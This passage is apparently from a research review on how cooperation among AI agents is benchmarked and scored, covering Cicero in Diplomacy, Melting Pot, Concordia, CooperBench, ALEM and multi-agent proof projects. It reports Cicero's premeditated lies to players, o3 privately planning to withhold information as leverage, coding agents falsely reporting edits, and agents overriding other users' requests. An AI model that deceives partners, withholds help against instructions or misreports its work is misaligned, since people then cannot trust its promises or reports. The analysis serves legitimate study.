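where u is the expected result, τ is a model of typical human play, and D measures how far π departs from τ. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the method predicts B 22% of the time. With λ = 0.1 it predicts B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. Cicero used a smaller λ when choosing its own moves than when predicting other people's, so it expected human habits from others and allowed itself more freedom to depart from them.

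Meta's researchers entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers also asked experts to rate messages written for 126 situations, and the experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and 37% notably good. But the headline result was the game score, which counts a centre the same whether it was won by betraying an ally or helping one.

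### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They tried to make it honest by basing each message on the move it planned to play at that moment, and by training it on examples in which players appeared to be telling the truth.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues searched the game records and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed this. This is hard to explain as a change of plan, because Cicero arranged the betrayal before it made the promise. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure, then told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

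These examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, estimated the frequency in 24 new games between Cicero and people who knew that a computer was playing. The human players recorded their planned moves before negotiating and labeled the messages they sent and received as truthful or not. A program then compared the moves players promised with the moves they made.

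| | Cicero to people | People to other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages followed by a broken commitment** | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| **Messages the recipient believed to be lies** | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| **Persuasion attempts that succeeded** | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did but seemed twice as dishonest. The figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and the program could not detect false promises of a general alliance. They still suggest that Cicero was more honest than the average player, which is compatible with the serious lies Park and colleagues found. It is defensible to call Cicero "largely honest" compared with other Diplomacy players, but not to claim that it would "never intentionally backstab", as Park and colleagues say one of its developers did.

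Cicero won 20 of these 24 games, but copies of it filled every place not taken by a person, 99 of the 168 in total. If all players had been equally skilled, a copy of Cicero would have won about 59% of the games, or 14. The result still favours Cicero, but by less than the 20 wins alone suggest.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested how much Cicero's score depended on negotiation. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, some copies could send ordinary messages, some only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of these conditions added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more in games with people, but a high score in Diplomacy is weak evidence of skill at negotiating.

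Meta's researchers worked on making Cicero honest, although the score did not directly reward honesty. Their reason was practical, since they thought honesty would help Cicero coordinate with allies, but the case still shows that developers do not build only what a benchmark measures. The researchers left most of the work of measuring Cicero's honesty to others.

### Melting Pot: testing agents in unfamiliar company

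DeepMind's Melting Pot covers many games instead of one. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues designed it to measure how well agents cope with others they have never met (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). They compare the problem to that of a self-driving car manufacturer that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

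Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a simulated world. They then test some of these agents in the same world alongside a background population, which the designers trained separately and kept hidden. Each pairing of a world with a background population is called a scenario. If focal agents are in the majority, the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when unfamiliar agents join them. A scenario with a focal minority usually tests whether they can adapt to the background population's habits. Another kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

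In Commons Harvest, one of Melting Pot's worlds, apples grow back only if the agents leave some on each patch. In Clean Up, berries stop growing if a river gets too dirty. Every agent benefits from a clean river but earns rewards only by picking berries. By version 2.0 in 2022, the suite had more than 50 worlds and 250 test scenarios. It also includes purely competitive and purely cooperative games. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), 37 of 50 worlds were counted as non-zero-sum.

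The main score is the average return of the m focal agents:

focal score = (sum of the focal agents' returns) / m.

The score excludes background agents' returns. Leibo and colleagues chose it because it is rigorous and easy to interpret, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) adds that many other reasonable-sounding measures do not work well across such a varied suite. Both papers suggest secondary measures, including how the background agents fare and how equally they share any benefit or harm.

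The main score can leave out harm to background agents, as the orchard example shows. Suppose two focal agents join one restrained background agent. If the focal agents are restrained, each of the three gets 5 apples. If the focal agents are greedy, they still get 5 each, but the background agent gets only 3. The focal score is 5 in both cases.

### The 2023 contest

One aim of a 2023 competition based on Melting Pot was to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The organisers offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 of computing for groups that needed it. The contest used four worlds and 51 hidden scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the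 best existing baseline.

The winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each world instead of training its agents. These included ways to tell focal agents from background ones, and the team refined the rules by watching the results. Teams with high focal scores often left the background agents badly off, and this was most severe among the hand-written entries. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent, then cooperated with each other by dividing the territory peacefully.

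Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare. For simplicity, they had defined welfare as the sum of everyone's returns, though they acknowledged alternatives such as the condition of the worst-off. They used this sum only to choose scenarios, not in the ranking. They had also assumed that agents trained by trial and error would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and did not account for people who wrote rules by hand.

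The aggregate score also let teams specialise. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others. The organisers suggest that ranking teams separately in each world would have prevented this, and that the hidden scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones.

### Were the winners prosocial?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities explained the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it seemed to require, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate labels and those not associated with lower scores, leaving seven.

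Their model gives each entry a probability θ of meeting each requirement and a base rate ρ that applies when a requirement is absent. It predicts the score by multiplying the seven resulting numbers. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95, a reciprocity ability of 0.5 and a convention-following ability of 0.8. In a scenario with none of the seven requirements, the predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. In one that requires only reciprocity and convention-following, it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.31. The researchers estimated each entry's abilities by working backwards from its scores in many scenarios.

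High-scoring entries did better on some abilities, but several low-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention-following. The top entries stood out most clearly for their high base rate, meaning that they did well in scenarios that required none of the listed abilities. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in such scenarios.

This is good reason to doubt that the ranking measured prosocial behaviour, but weaker evidence about which entries were prosocial. Some labels applied to only a few scenarios, and for several entries the model predicted scores too poorly to use. The model also infers abilities from the focal scores, so an entry that did well in a "reciprocity" scenario by exploiting the background agents would seem to be good at reciprocity. The background agents' low returns are more direct evidence, since they measure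 how those agents fared.

### Concordia: negotiation in words

Many of the same organisers then turned to agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a contest held in late 2024. Concordia is a text simulation in which agents say in ordinary language what they want to do. Another language model decides what happens, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest used five kinds of situation.

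| Situation | What agents have to do |
|---|---|
| **Haggling** | Merchants agree on prices for fruit |
| **State formation** | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and keep their own villagers satisfied |
| **Labour action** | Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, knowing that anyone who keeps working still gets paid |
| **Pub coordination** | Friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may be closed |
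| **Reality show** | Contestants talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt |

As in Melting Pot, entries met unfamiliar partners in hidden scenarios, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. The organisers tried to avoid the conflict between individual and group scores by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone. The orchard does not meet this condition, because a greedy agent always gets an extra apple, but it might if the other two agents refused to share the second harvest with anyone who had been greedy in the first. With suitable scenarios, organisers can use individual returns as a cooperation score without deciding how to compare one agent's welfare with another's. But how well the score measures cooperation then depends on the scenarios, and the organisers deliberately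 included some with uncooperative partners.

All 25 final entries in the Concordia contest used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. Contestants wrote the surrounding code, which managed the agent's memory and prompts. Entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in each scenario, to 1, the best. Only five were clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The average entry's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of the following that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

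Smith and colleagues warn that several contestants' agents had scored much higher in the public scenarios, which suggests overfitting. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text. The findings therefore show what contestants could achieve with a small model in 2024, but are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of 2026 cooperate.

The organisers ranked entries by Elo because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. Three other ranking methods produced the same top three, which makes it less likely that the choice of formula decided the winners. The objection from the Melting Pot contest still applies, because all four methods used only the entries' own scores and did not measure how their partners fared.

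### What these tests cost, and who uses them

Some mixed-motive tests are inexpensive. The 24 Diplomacy games with people took more than 200 player-hours. Each player earned at least $70 per game, so 69 places cost at least $4,830. Many laboratories could afford this, but they would also need experienced players who were free for the same three hours.

Melting Pot's tests run automatically, without people. Most of the work went into building it, and Leibo and colleagues compare creating a single test environment to designing a new computer game. They saved labour by reusing each world with different trained partners, but still had to choose rewards that would produce the behaviour they wanted in these partners, train them and check the results. Running the test is more demanding than running a chess match. In the contest, a complete evaluation consisted of 51 scenarios with 80 episodes each,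 or 4,080 episodes per submission.

Concordia's scenarios are easier to vary because organisers can change the time, place and number of players by editing text. Its running costs come from the language models that play every character and decide what happens. The organisers limited how often an agent could call the model at each step and let teams submit only once a day during development. Scoring is also automatic, but it relies on a language model's account of events, which is harder to check than a count of Diplomacy's supply centres.

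The two contests show that researchers will work on mixed-motive problems when someone supplies a score, a deadline and some money. Use outside contests is harder to judge. The surveys that found StarCraft dominant covered cooperative learning only up to 2022, the year after Melting Pot appeared, so they can't show whether Melting Pot later became widely used.

Some researchers use Melting Pot in simplified form. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests a method for agents that communicate, used four of its worlds but left out the hidden scenarios, which removed the unfamiliar partners, and added all the agents' rewards into one shared score, which removed any conflict of interest. The change was reasonable because the paper's stated subject was cooperative performance rather than adapting to strangers, but it also turned an awkward benchmark into the kind that is easiest to score.

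Speed is a clearer complaint. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of nine environments for social dilemmas, was built largely because earlier ones ran too slowly. It reports training at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0 on the same machine. It also criticises existing environments for offering too few kinds of scenario and no standard way to evaluate social dilemmas, which is partly a complaint about validity.

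On this limited evidence, inconvenience explains the partial use of Melting Pot better than doubts about its validity do. Researchers who simplified or replaced it cited speed or a different research question. The most detailed criticism of its score came from people who had helped to build it or run the contest, and they kept working on such tests. But convenience and validity are hard to separate. Melting Pot's designers left the background agents out of the main score to get one clear number for the whole suite, and contestants then won by neglecting those agents. A panel of measures covering individual returns, group welfare and equality would reveal this neglect, but as in the orchard, different measures would sometimes produce different winners.

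## Language models: what recent tests reward and what they leave out

The Concordia contest tested language models as negotiators, but most of the tests that developers advertise give one model a question or a task, with no opponent or partner, and check the result. Games with a winner have returned on a smaller scale, and since late 2025 several groups have published tests of how well language models work together.

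### Chess again, then Werewolf

In August 2025 Google launched Game Arena, a public platform on its data-science site Kaggle where language models play games against each other. It opened with chess, although specialised chess programs would beat every language model. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* justifies using games on the grounds that they are easy to score, with a "clear, unambiguous signal of success".

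The announcement contrasts games with fixed sets of questions and with human judging. A model may have seen the answers to fixed questions during training, and once the best models score close to 100%, the questions no longer distinguish between them. Human judges avoid both problems, but their preferences are subjective. In a game, the opponent keeps supplying new problems, which get harder as the models improve.

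Game Arena ranks models by an all-play-all system, with more than a hundred matches between every pair. Eight models make 28 pairs and need over 2,800 matches, while 16 models make 120 pairs and need over 12,000. Each pair needs this many because a hundred games between equal players, with no draws, give a win rate with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Google also staged a knockout exhibition with expert commentary, but its results did not affect the ranking.

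Poker and Werewolf followed in February 2026. In Werewolf, a team of villagers talks and votes to find the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as the platform's first team game and says it tests communication and negotiation. At that point, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf.

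Like robot football, Werewolf measures teamwork by wins. Villagers do better if they pool what they know, but a model also gets credit for deceiving the villagers when it plays a werewolf. Kelly presents this as an advantage because researchers can study deception where it does no harm.

Game Arena is good evidence that easy scoring still attracts people to competitive games, because Google gave this reason at the launch, whereas the recollections about Go came years later. But Google also mentioned Google DeepMind's long history with games in the announcement, and the live broadcasts suggest that publicity mattered too.

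### What developers advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing new models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases and sorted them into 22 categories of ability, including coding, mathematics, translation, writing style and the use of software tools.

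None of the 22 categories is for cooperation with other agents. This observation comes from the published list, and Baack and colleagues do not report it as a finding. A benchmark that involves some teamwork could be in another category, such as strategic planning. The survey also left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers may have reported tests of cooperation there, or run such tests without reporting them.

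The list has no category for beating an opponent either. Developers mostly advertise what a model can do alone, so the list offers little support for the idea that they favour competition over cooperation.

Easy scoring helps to explain which abilities developers advertise. The most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. It is a school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Baack and colleagues note that tests of mathematics and coding can draw on existing competitions and standard procedures, much as chess programmers could borrow from chess players.

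But 146 benchmarks, or 63.2% of the total, were each highlighted by only one developer, so developers did not choose benchmarks mainly for comparability, which is also part of evaluation convenience. Developers also kept citing Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, after its answers were questioned. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came out after this criticism.

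Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve partly as marketing. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that developers seek the most convenient score, since a developer that wanted a fair comparison would use the same tests as its rivals. Convenience may still have determined which tests existed for marketing departments to choose from.

### The price of interaction

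Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* that researchers prefer question-and-answer tests for their convenience, since a model can answer each question in a single pass and a program can then calculate its accuracy. In an interactive test, models take many steps, generate much more text and have to repeat the test several times.

Interactive tests must be repeated many times to give a precise score, because each game or negotiation yields only one result. If a model gets half of 500 independent questions right, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. An interactive test with a 50% success rate needs 500 complete attempts to be equally precise, and each attempt may require hundreds of responses from every agent.

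The same paper reports tests of 41 models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on tests of individual ability, such as mathematics and coding, rose from 23% to 64% between the first and third generations. On tests of understanding other people's beliefs and emotions, it rose only from 44% to 55%. Among models of this size, up to Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, accuracy on a test of planning with others stayed between about 20% and 35%.

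These figures suggest that progress on individual tasks does not automatically carry over to teamwork. They do not measure the size of the difference well, because ten points may be harder to gain on one test than on another. The planning test also had only 198 written questions about four cooperative games. It measured whether a model could choose a good move, not whether two models could work together for a whole game.

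### Rewards that a program can check

Easy scoring influences training as well as testing. To train a model on mathematics, developers can have it write several solutions to a problem and use a program to check the answers. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and a correct solution scores 1 point and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. One common method then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones and less likely to produce solutions like the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

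As in Go, the same score can therefore both test a model and train it. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalised this as the "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify. On this view, training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a computer can check many solutions quickly, with little error, and rank them by quality. The "law" is a rule of thumb, and Wei did not derive the proportionality from measurements.

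Chess meets these conditions, but so do mathematics and much of programming, which have no opponent. Some cooperative tasks also meet them, such as two agents writing a program together, because a computer can test the program. Bargaining is harder to verify because people disagree about which division of the gains is fair. The verifier's law therefore predicts slow progress on some mixed-motive problems, but not on cooperation in general.

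Hu, Yan and colleagues object that the usual training methods assume one correct answer or one preferred way of behaving, while good behaviour towards a partner depends on who the partner is. This objection is strongest when the partners are unfamiliar or want different things. A team whose members are known and whose product can be checked can still have a stable reward.

Some researchers have also used zero-sum self-play to train language models. SPIRAL (2025) trained models on simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a tiny version of poker, and reported better scores on mathematics tests afterwards. The aim was to develop reasoning that would carry over to other tasks, and the games were an easy source of rewards.

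### Two programmers and one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use ordinary software tests to score cooperation. "Cooperation is hard to evaluate," they write, "but we make the product of the cooperation verifiable."

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and cannot see each other's changes, but they can send messages at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

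The researchers wrote compatible features whose code is likely to conflict. In 77.3% of tasks, even the reference solutions conflict when merged directly, so skilled programmers would have to discuss where their changes go and how they fit together. To make many tasks with little effort, the researchers grouped the features into pools and used every possible pair within each pool, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks.

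Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, while a single agent given both features succeeded about twice as often. The single agent also had to get both features right, so that requirement doesn't by itself explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but these did not significantly improve the pairs' success. The messages did reduce conflicts between the two sets of changes. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of attempts led to a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one failed attempt, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

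Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to see why they failed. In 42%, an agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing, in 32% an agent did not keep a commitment, and in 26% communication broke down. An agent might promise to add a check at a certain line and then report that it had done so when it had not, and its partner had no way to find out.

This last problem comes partly from the design. The paired agents couldn't look at each other's changes, as human programmers usually can, while the single agent had the advantage of seeing all the code. The study also had no human pairs for comparison. The results show that these models did badly in separate workspaces, but not how much of the difference would remain if the paired agents could inspect each other's work.

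### Helping at no cost

Agents may fail as a team because they cannot do the work or because they do not help each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these causes in a much simpler setting.

Ten copies of a model play as agents in a 20-round game. Each starts with some of 100 pieces of information and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory shows who has what. Agents can request and send any number of pieces for free, and a sender keeps its own copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate. Sending information doesn't affect the sender's revenue, so an agent gains nothing by refusing.

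An agent does best by asking for everything it needs, sending whatever others ask for and submitting finished tasks at once. A task normally takes two rounds, one to collect the information and one to submit. Ten agents with two tasks each should therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the system makes all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents that fail to send information. If the system answers all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents that fail to ask for the right things or to submit their work. The table gives the percentage of the 204 tasks that were completed.

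| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

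OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, so it evidently understood the task. Without that help, it did far worse than the smaller o3-mini. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

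A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Stating the best policy in the instructions almost doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Both changes are easy to make, which suggests that these models were already capable of the cooperation they had not shown.

The causes are hard to separate cleanly. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the system made the requests automatically. Unwillingness to help does not explain this drop well. The large number of automatic requests may have confused the model or changed how it interpreted the game.

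The study found no clear relationship between general ability and group performance, but it tested only eight models, so it could easily have missed a real one. It also doesn't show that training on checkable rewards makes models selfish, because o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came near opposite ends of the table, and both are reasoning models, which developers train heavily with automatic rewards.

### Acting at the same moment

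ALEM is a more demanding test, set in a computer-generated survival world. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. The world assigns these requirements anew each game, so a team cannot simply memorise a routine.

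A single number, α, sets the difficulty. Each agent has a speciality, and an agent that attempts another agent's speciality succeeds with probability 1 − α. On the hardest setting tested, α is 0.9, so a non-specialist succeeds one time in ten. A higher α also leaves less time to hand over a job and makes it more likely that a task needs the whole team.

The scoring separates coordination from other progress, which a football result does not do. The table shows each score on the hardest setting as a percentage of the maximum for its category. All three members of each language-model team used the same model.

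| Team | Other progress | Coordination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| **Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters** | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| **Average of 13 language models** | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| **Best agents trained for a billion steps in this world** | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| **Three of the researchers, one session** | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

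GPT-5.4 did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on coordination but came close on other progress. Yet GPT-5.4 agents traded items more often, about 49 times per evaluation compared with 29, so counting trades would have been an easy but misleading way to measure cooperation. Removing communication cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its other progress fell much less. Messages were therefore useful in ALEM, unlike in CooperBench, perhaps because ALEM's tasks depend so heavily on timing.

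Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams made up of different models. Each team's baseline was the average score its three models had achieved when working with copies of themselves. In one team, Gemini and two Gemma models had scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8% on coordination with their copies, an average of 11.9%. Together they scored 5.0%, or 8.6% after switching roles. All six teams coordinated worse than their baselines, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, though five made more progress on other tasks. The drop in coordination resembles the one between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi, but six teams are too few to establish whether unfamiliar conventions caused it.

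Cost limited the experiment, as one would expect from the argument about interactive tests. The researchers ran 20 games per difficulty for freely available models but only ten for Gemini and GPT-5.4, because of the price of access. In the even smaller human session, players had completed 455 of a possible 10,000 steps when their two hours ran out, so their score is weak evidence of how well people could eventually do.

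### Agents that work for different people

CooperBench and ALEM tested models that now have successors. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) tested more recent leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

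The problems varied by model and environment. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Newer models still had difficulty. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, and requiring agents to read their messages before ordering helped with food orders. Paliskara and colleagues released three of the environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench, so other groups can repeat this comparison.

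Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### A thousand agents and one proof

Very large teams of agents have nevertheless done impressive work in mathematics, writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Safely scaling multi-agent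 teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) then described how a larger team proved Fermat's theorem again.

| | Fermat, first proof | Classification of groups | Fermat, second proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | Dozens | Dozens | 1,000 |
| **Time** | 11 days | 24 days | 28.7 hours |
| **Lines of Lean** | 13 million | 43.1 million | About 1.9 million |
| **Human direction** | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents | None during the run, apart from automatic reminders |
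| **Starting plan** | Developed on a shared platform | A blueprint based on the published literature | 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof |

In the second Fermat project, one agent led and 999 helped. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts. Agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database. They submitted their proofs to a shared collection of code, where a grader checked them.

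The proof checker probably helped these teams a great deal. An agent in CooperBench had to trust its partner's claim that a change was in place, but an agent writing Lean can rely on another agent's result once the checker has accepted it, and needs to understand only the statement, not the proof. The agents could also run the checker throughout the project, whereas CooperBench hid its tests until the end. Such a checker scores each contribution as well as the joint result.

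The first Fermat project used the Lean checker from the start, but its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and, as Anthropic puts it, "stopped collaborating effectively". The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, the key idea was a single tree of linked statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. Any agent could see which statements still needed a proof. The scoring stayed the same while the organisation of the work changed, so better organisation is the more likely reason for the improvement.

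The second project used a newer model and managed without Prove2Me, possibly because stronger models no longer need such a platform. Its ready-made list of milestones or the 47 earlier results could also have made up for the platform's absence. None of these projects compared the team with a single agent given the same amount of computing, so they do not show how much the teamwork contributed.

Another of Anthropic's experiments did compare a team with agents working independently. A Chinese summary on the news site Huxiu reports that 45 agents shared a forum while they looked for security flaws in 15 software projects, and another agent judged whether each find was new and real. The team found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. But the team generated about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were in code that the independent agents had not been asked to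 search. Within the same code, the two methods needed similar amounts of text per flaw. The two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. Agents can therefore divide up work usefully without a proof checker, although this team still had an automatic judge.

Cooperation was also easier for the proof teams than for the agents in *Worse Together*, because all members of a proof team shared one goal. In the second Fermat project, they were also copies of the same model with a designated leader. The teams' success is strong evidence that language models can cooperate when they share a goal and their work can be checked, but only weak evidence that agents with different goals can cooperate.

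Commercial demand may explain the timing of the new tests better than any improvement in scoring. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* says that work with AI was until recently a "single-player" experience, with one person using one agent. A company selling such a product had little reason to test how agents get along, even though researchers had been scoring teamwork automatically in StarCraft and Hanabi since 2019. Paliskara and colleagues justify their benchmark by pointing to new products that let several people's agents share a workspace or a shopping cart.

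## Safety properties: are they neglected because they are hard to score?

If commercial demand explains why developers started testing teamwork, it may also explain how they treat safety. The usual argument is that researchers neglect safety because it is hard to score. This combines two claims, that safety gets too little research and that the difficulty of scoring it is the cause, and either could be true without the other. Researchers might neglect properties that are easy to score because nobody pays for the work, or put great effort into properties they cannot yet score well.

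### How much research is about safety?

Counts of safety research differ mainly in what they include. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put the share at 5% for American authors. People still quote the 2% figure, but the papers behind it are now at least four years old.

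Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security. The total at six conferences rose by 19% in 2025, to 1,521 papers, of which 641 concerned security and safety. Responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of four large general conferences, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

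Safety research has grown rapidly under a narrower definition. The table covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of those four conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, counting work on interpretability and misbehaving models as safety but leaving out fairness and truthfulness. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS.

| Year | Share about safety | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
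|---|---|---|---|
| **2019** | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| **2022** | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| **2023** | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| **2024** | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| **2025** | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| **2026** | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The two counts are not fully consistent. For 2025, the language model identified 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford HAI's keywords matched 641 papers on security and safety at six. Keywords miss papers that use other terms, and a language model may include papers that don't meet the definition. Both counts leave out work that companies keep private or publish only on their own websites.

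Whether 8% is too little depends on the right share, which *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a count of companies' own publications, treats as a separate and much harder question than measuring the actual share. Stanford HAI reports that recorded incidents of harm or near-harm from AI rose by 55% in 2025, to 362, much faster than the number of responsible-AI papers. But wider use of AI would produce more incidents even if each system became safer. The claim that researchers hardly study safety was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date, at least for these conferences, though one can still argue that they study it too little.

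### What developers report

The gap between safety and capability is much wider in what developers publish about their models. Stanford HAI checked seven leading models against nine capability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and other aspects of responsible AI.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 8 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 8 | 1 |
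| **Gemini 3** | 8 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 6 | 0 |
| **Mistral 3 Large** | 3 | 1 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 3 | 0 |
| **Grok 4.1** | 0 | 0 |

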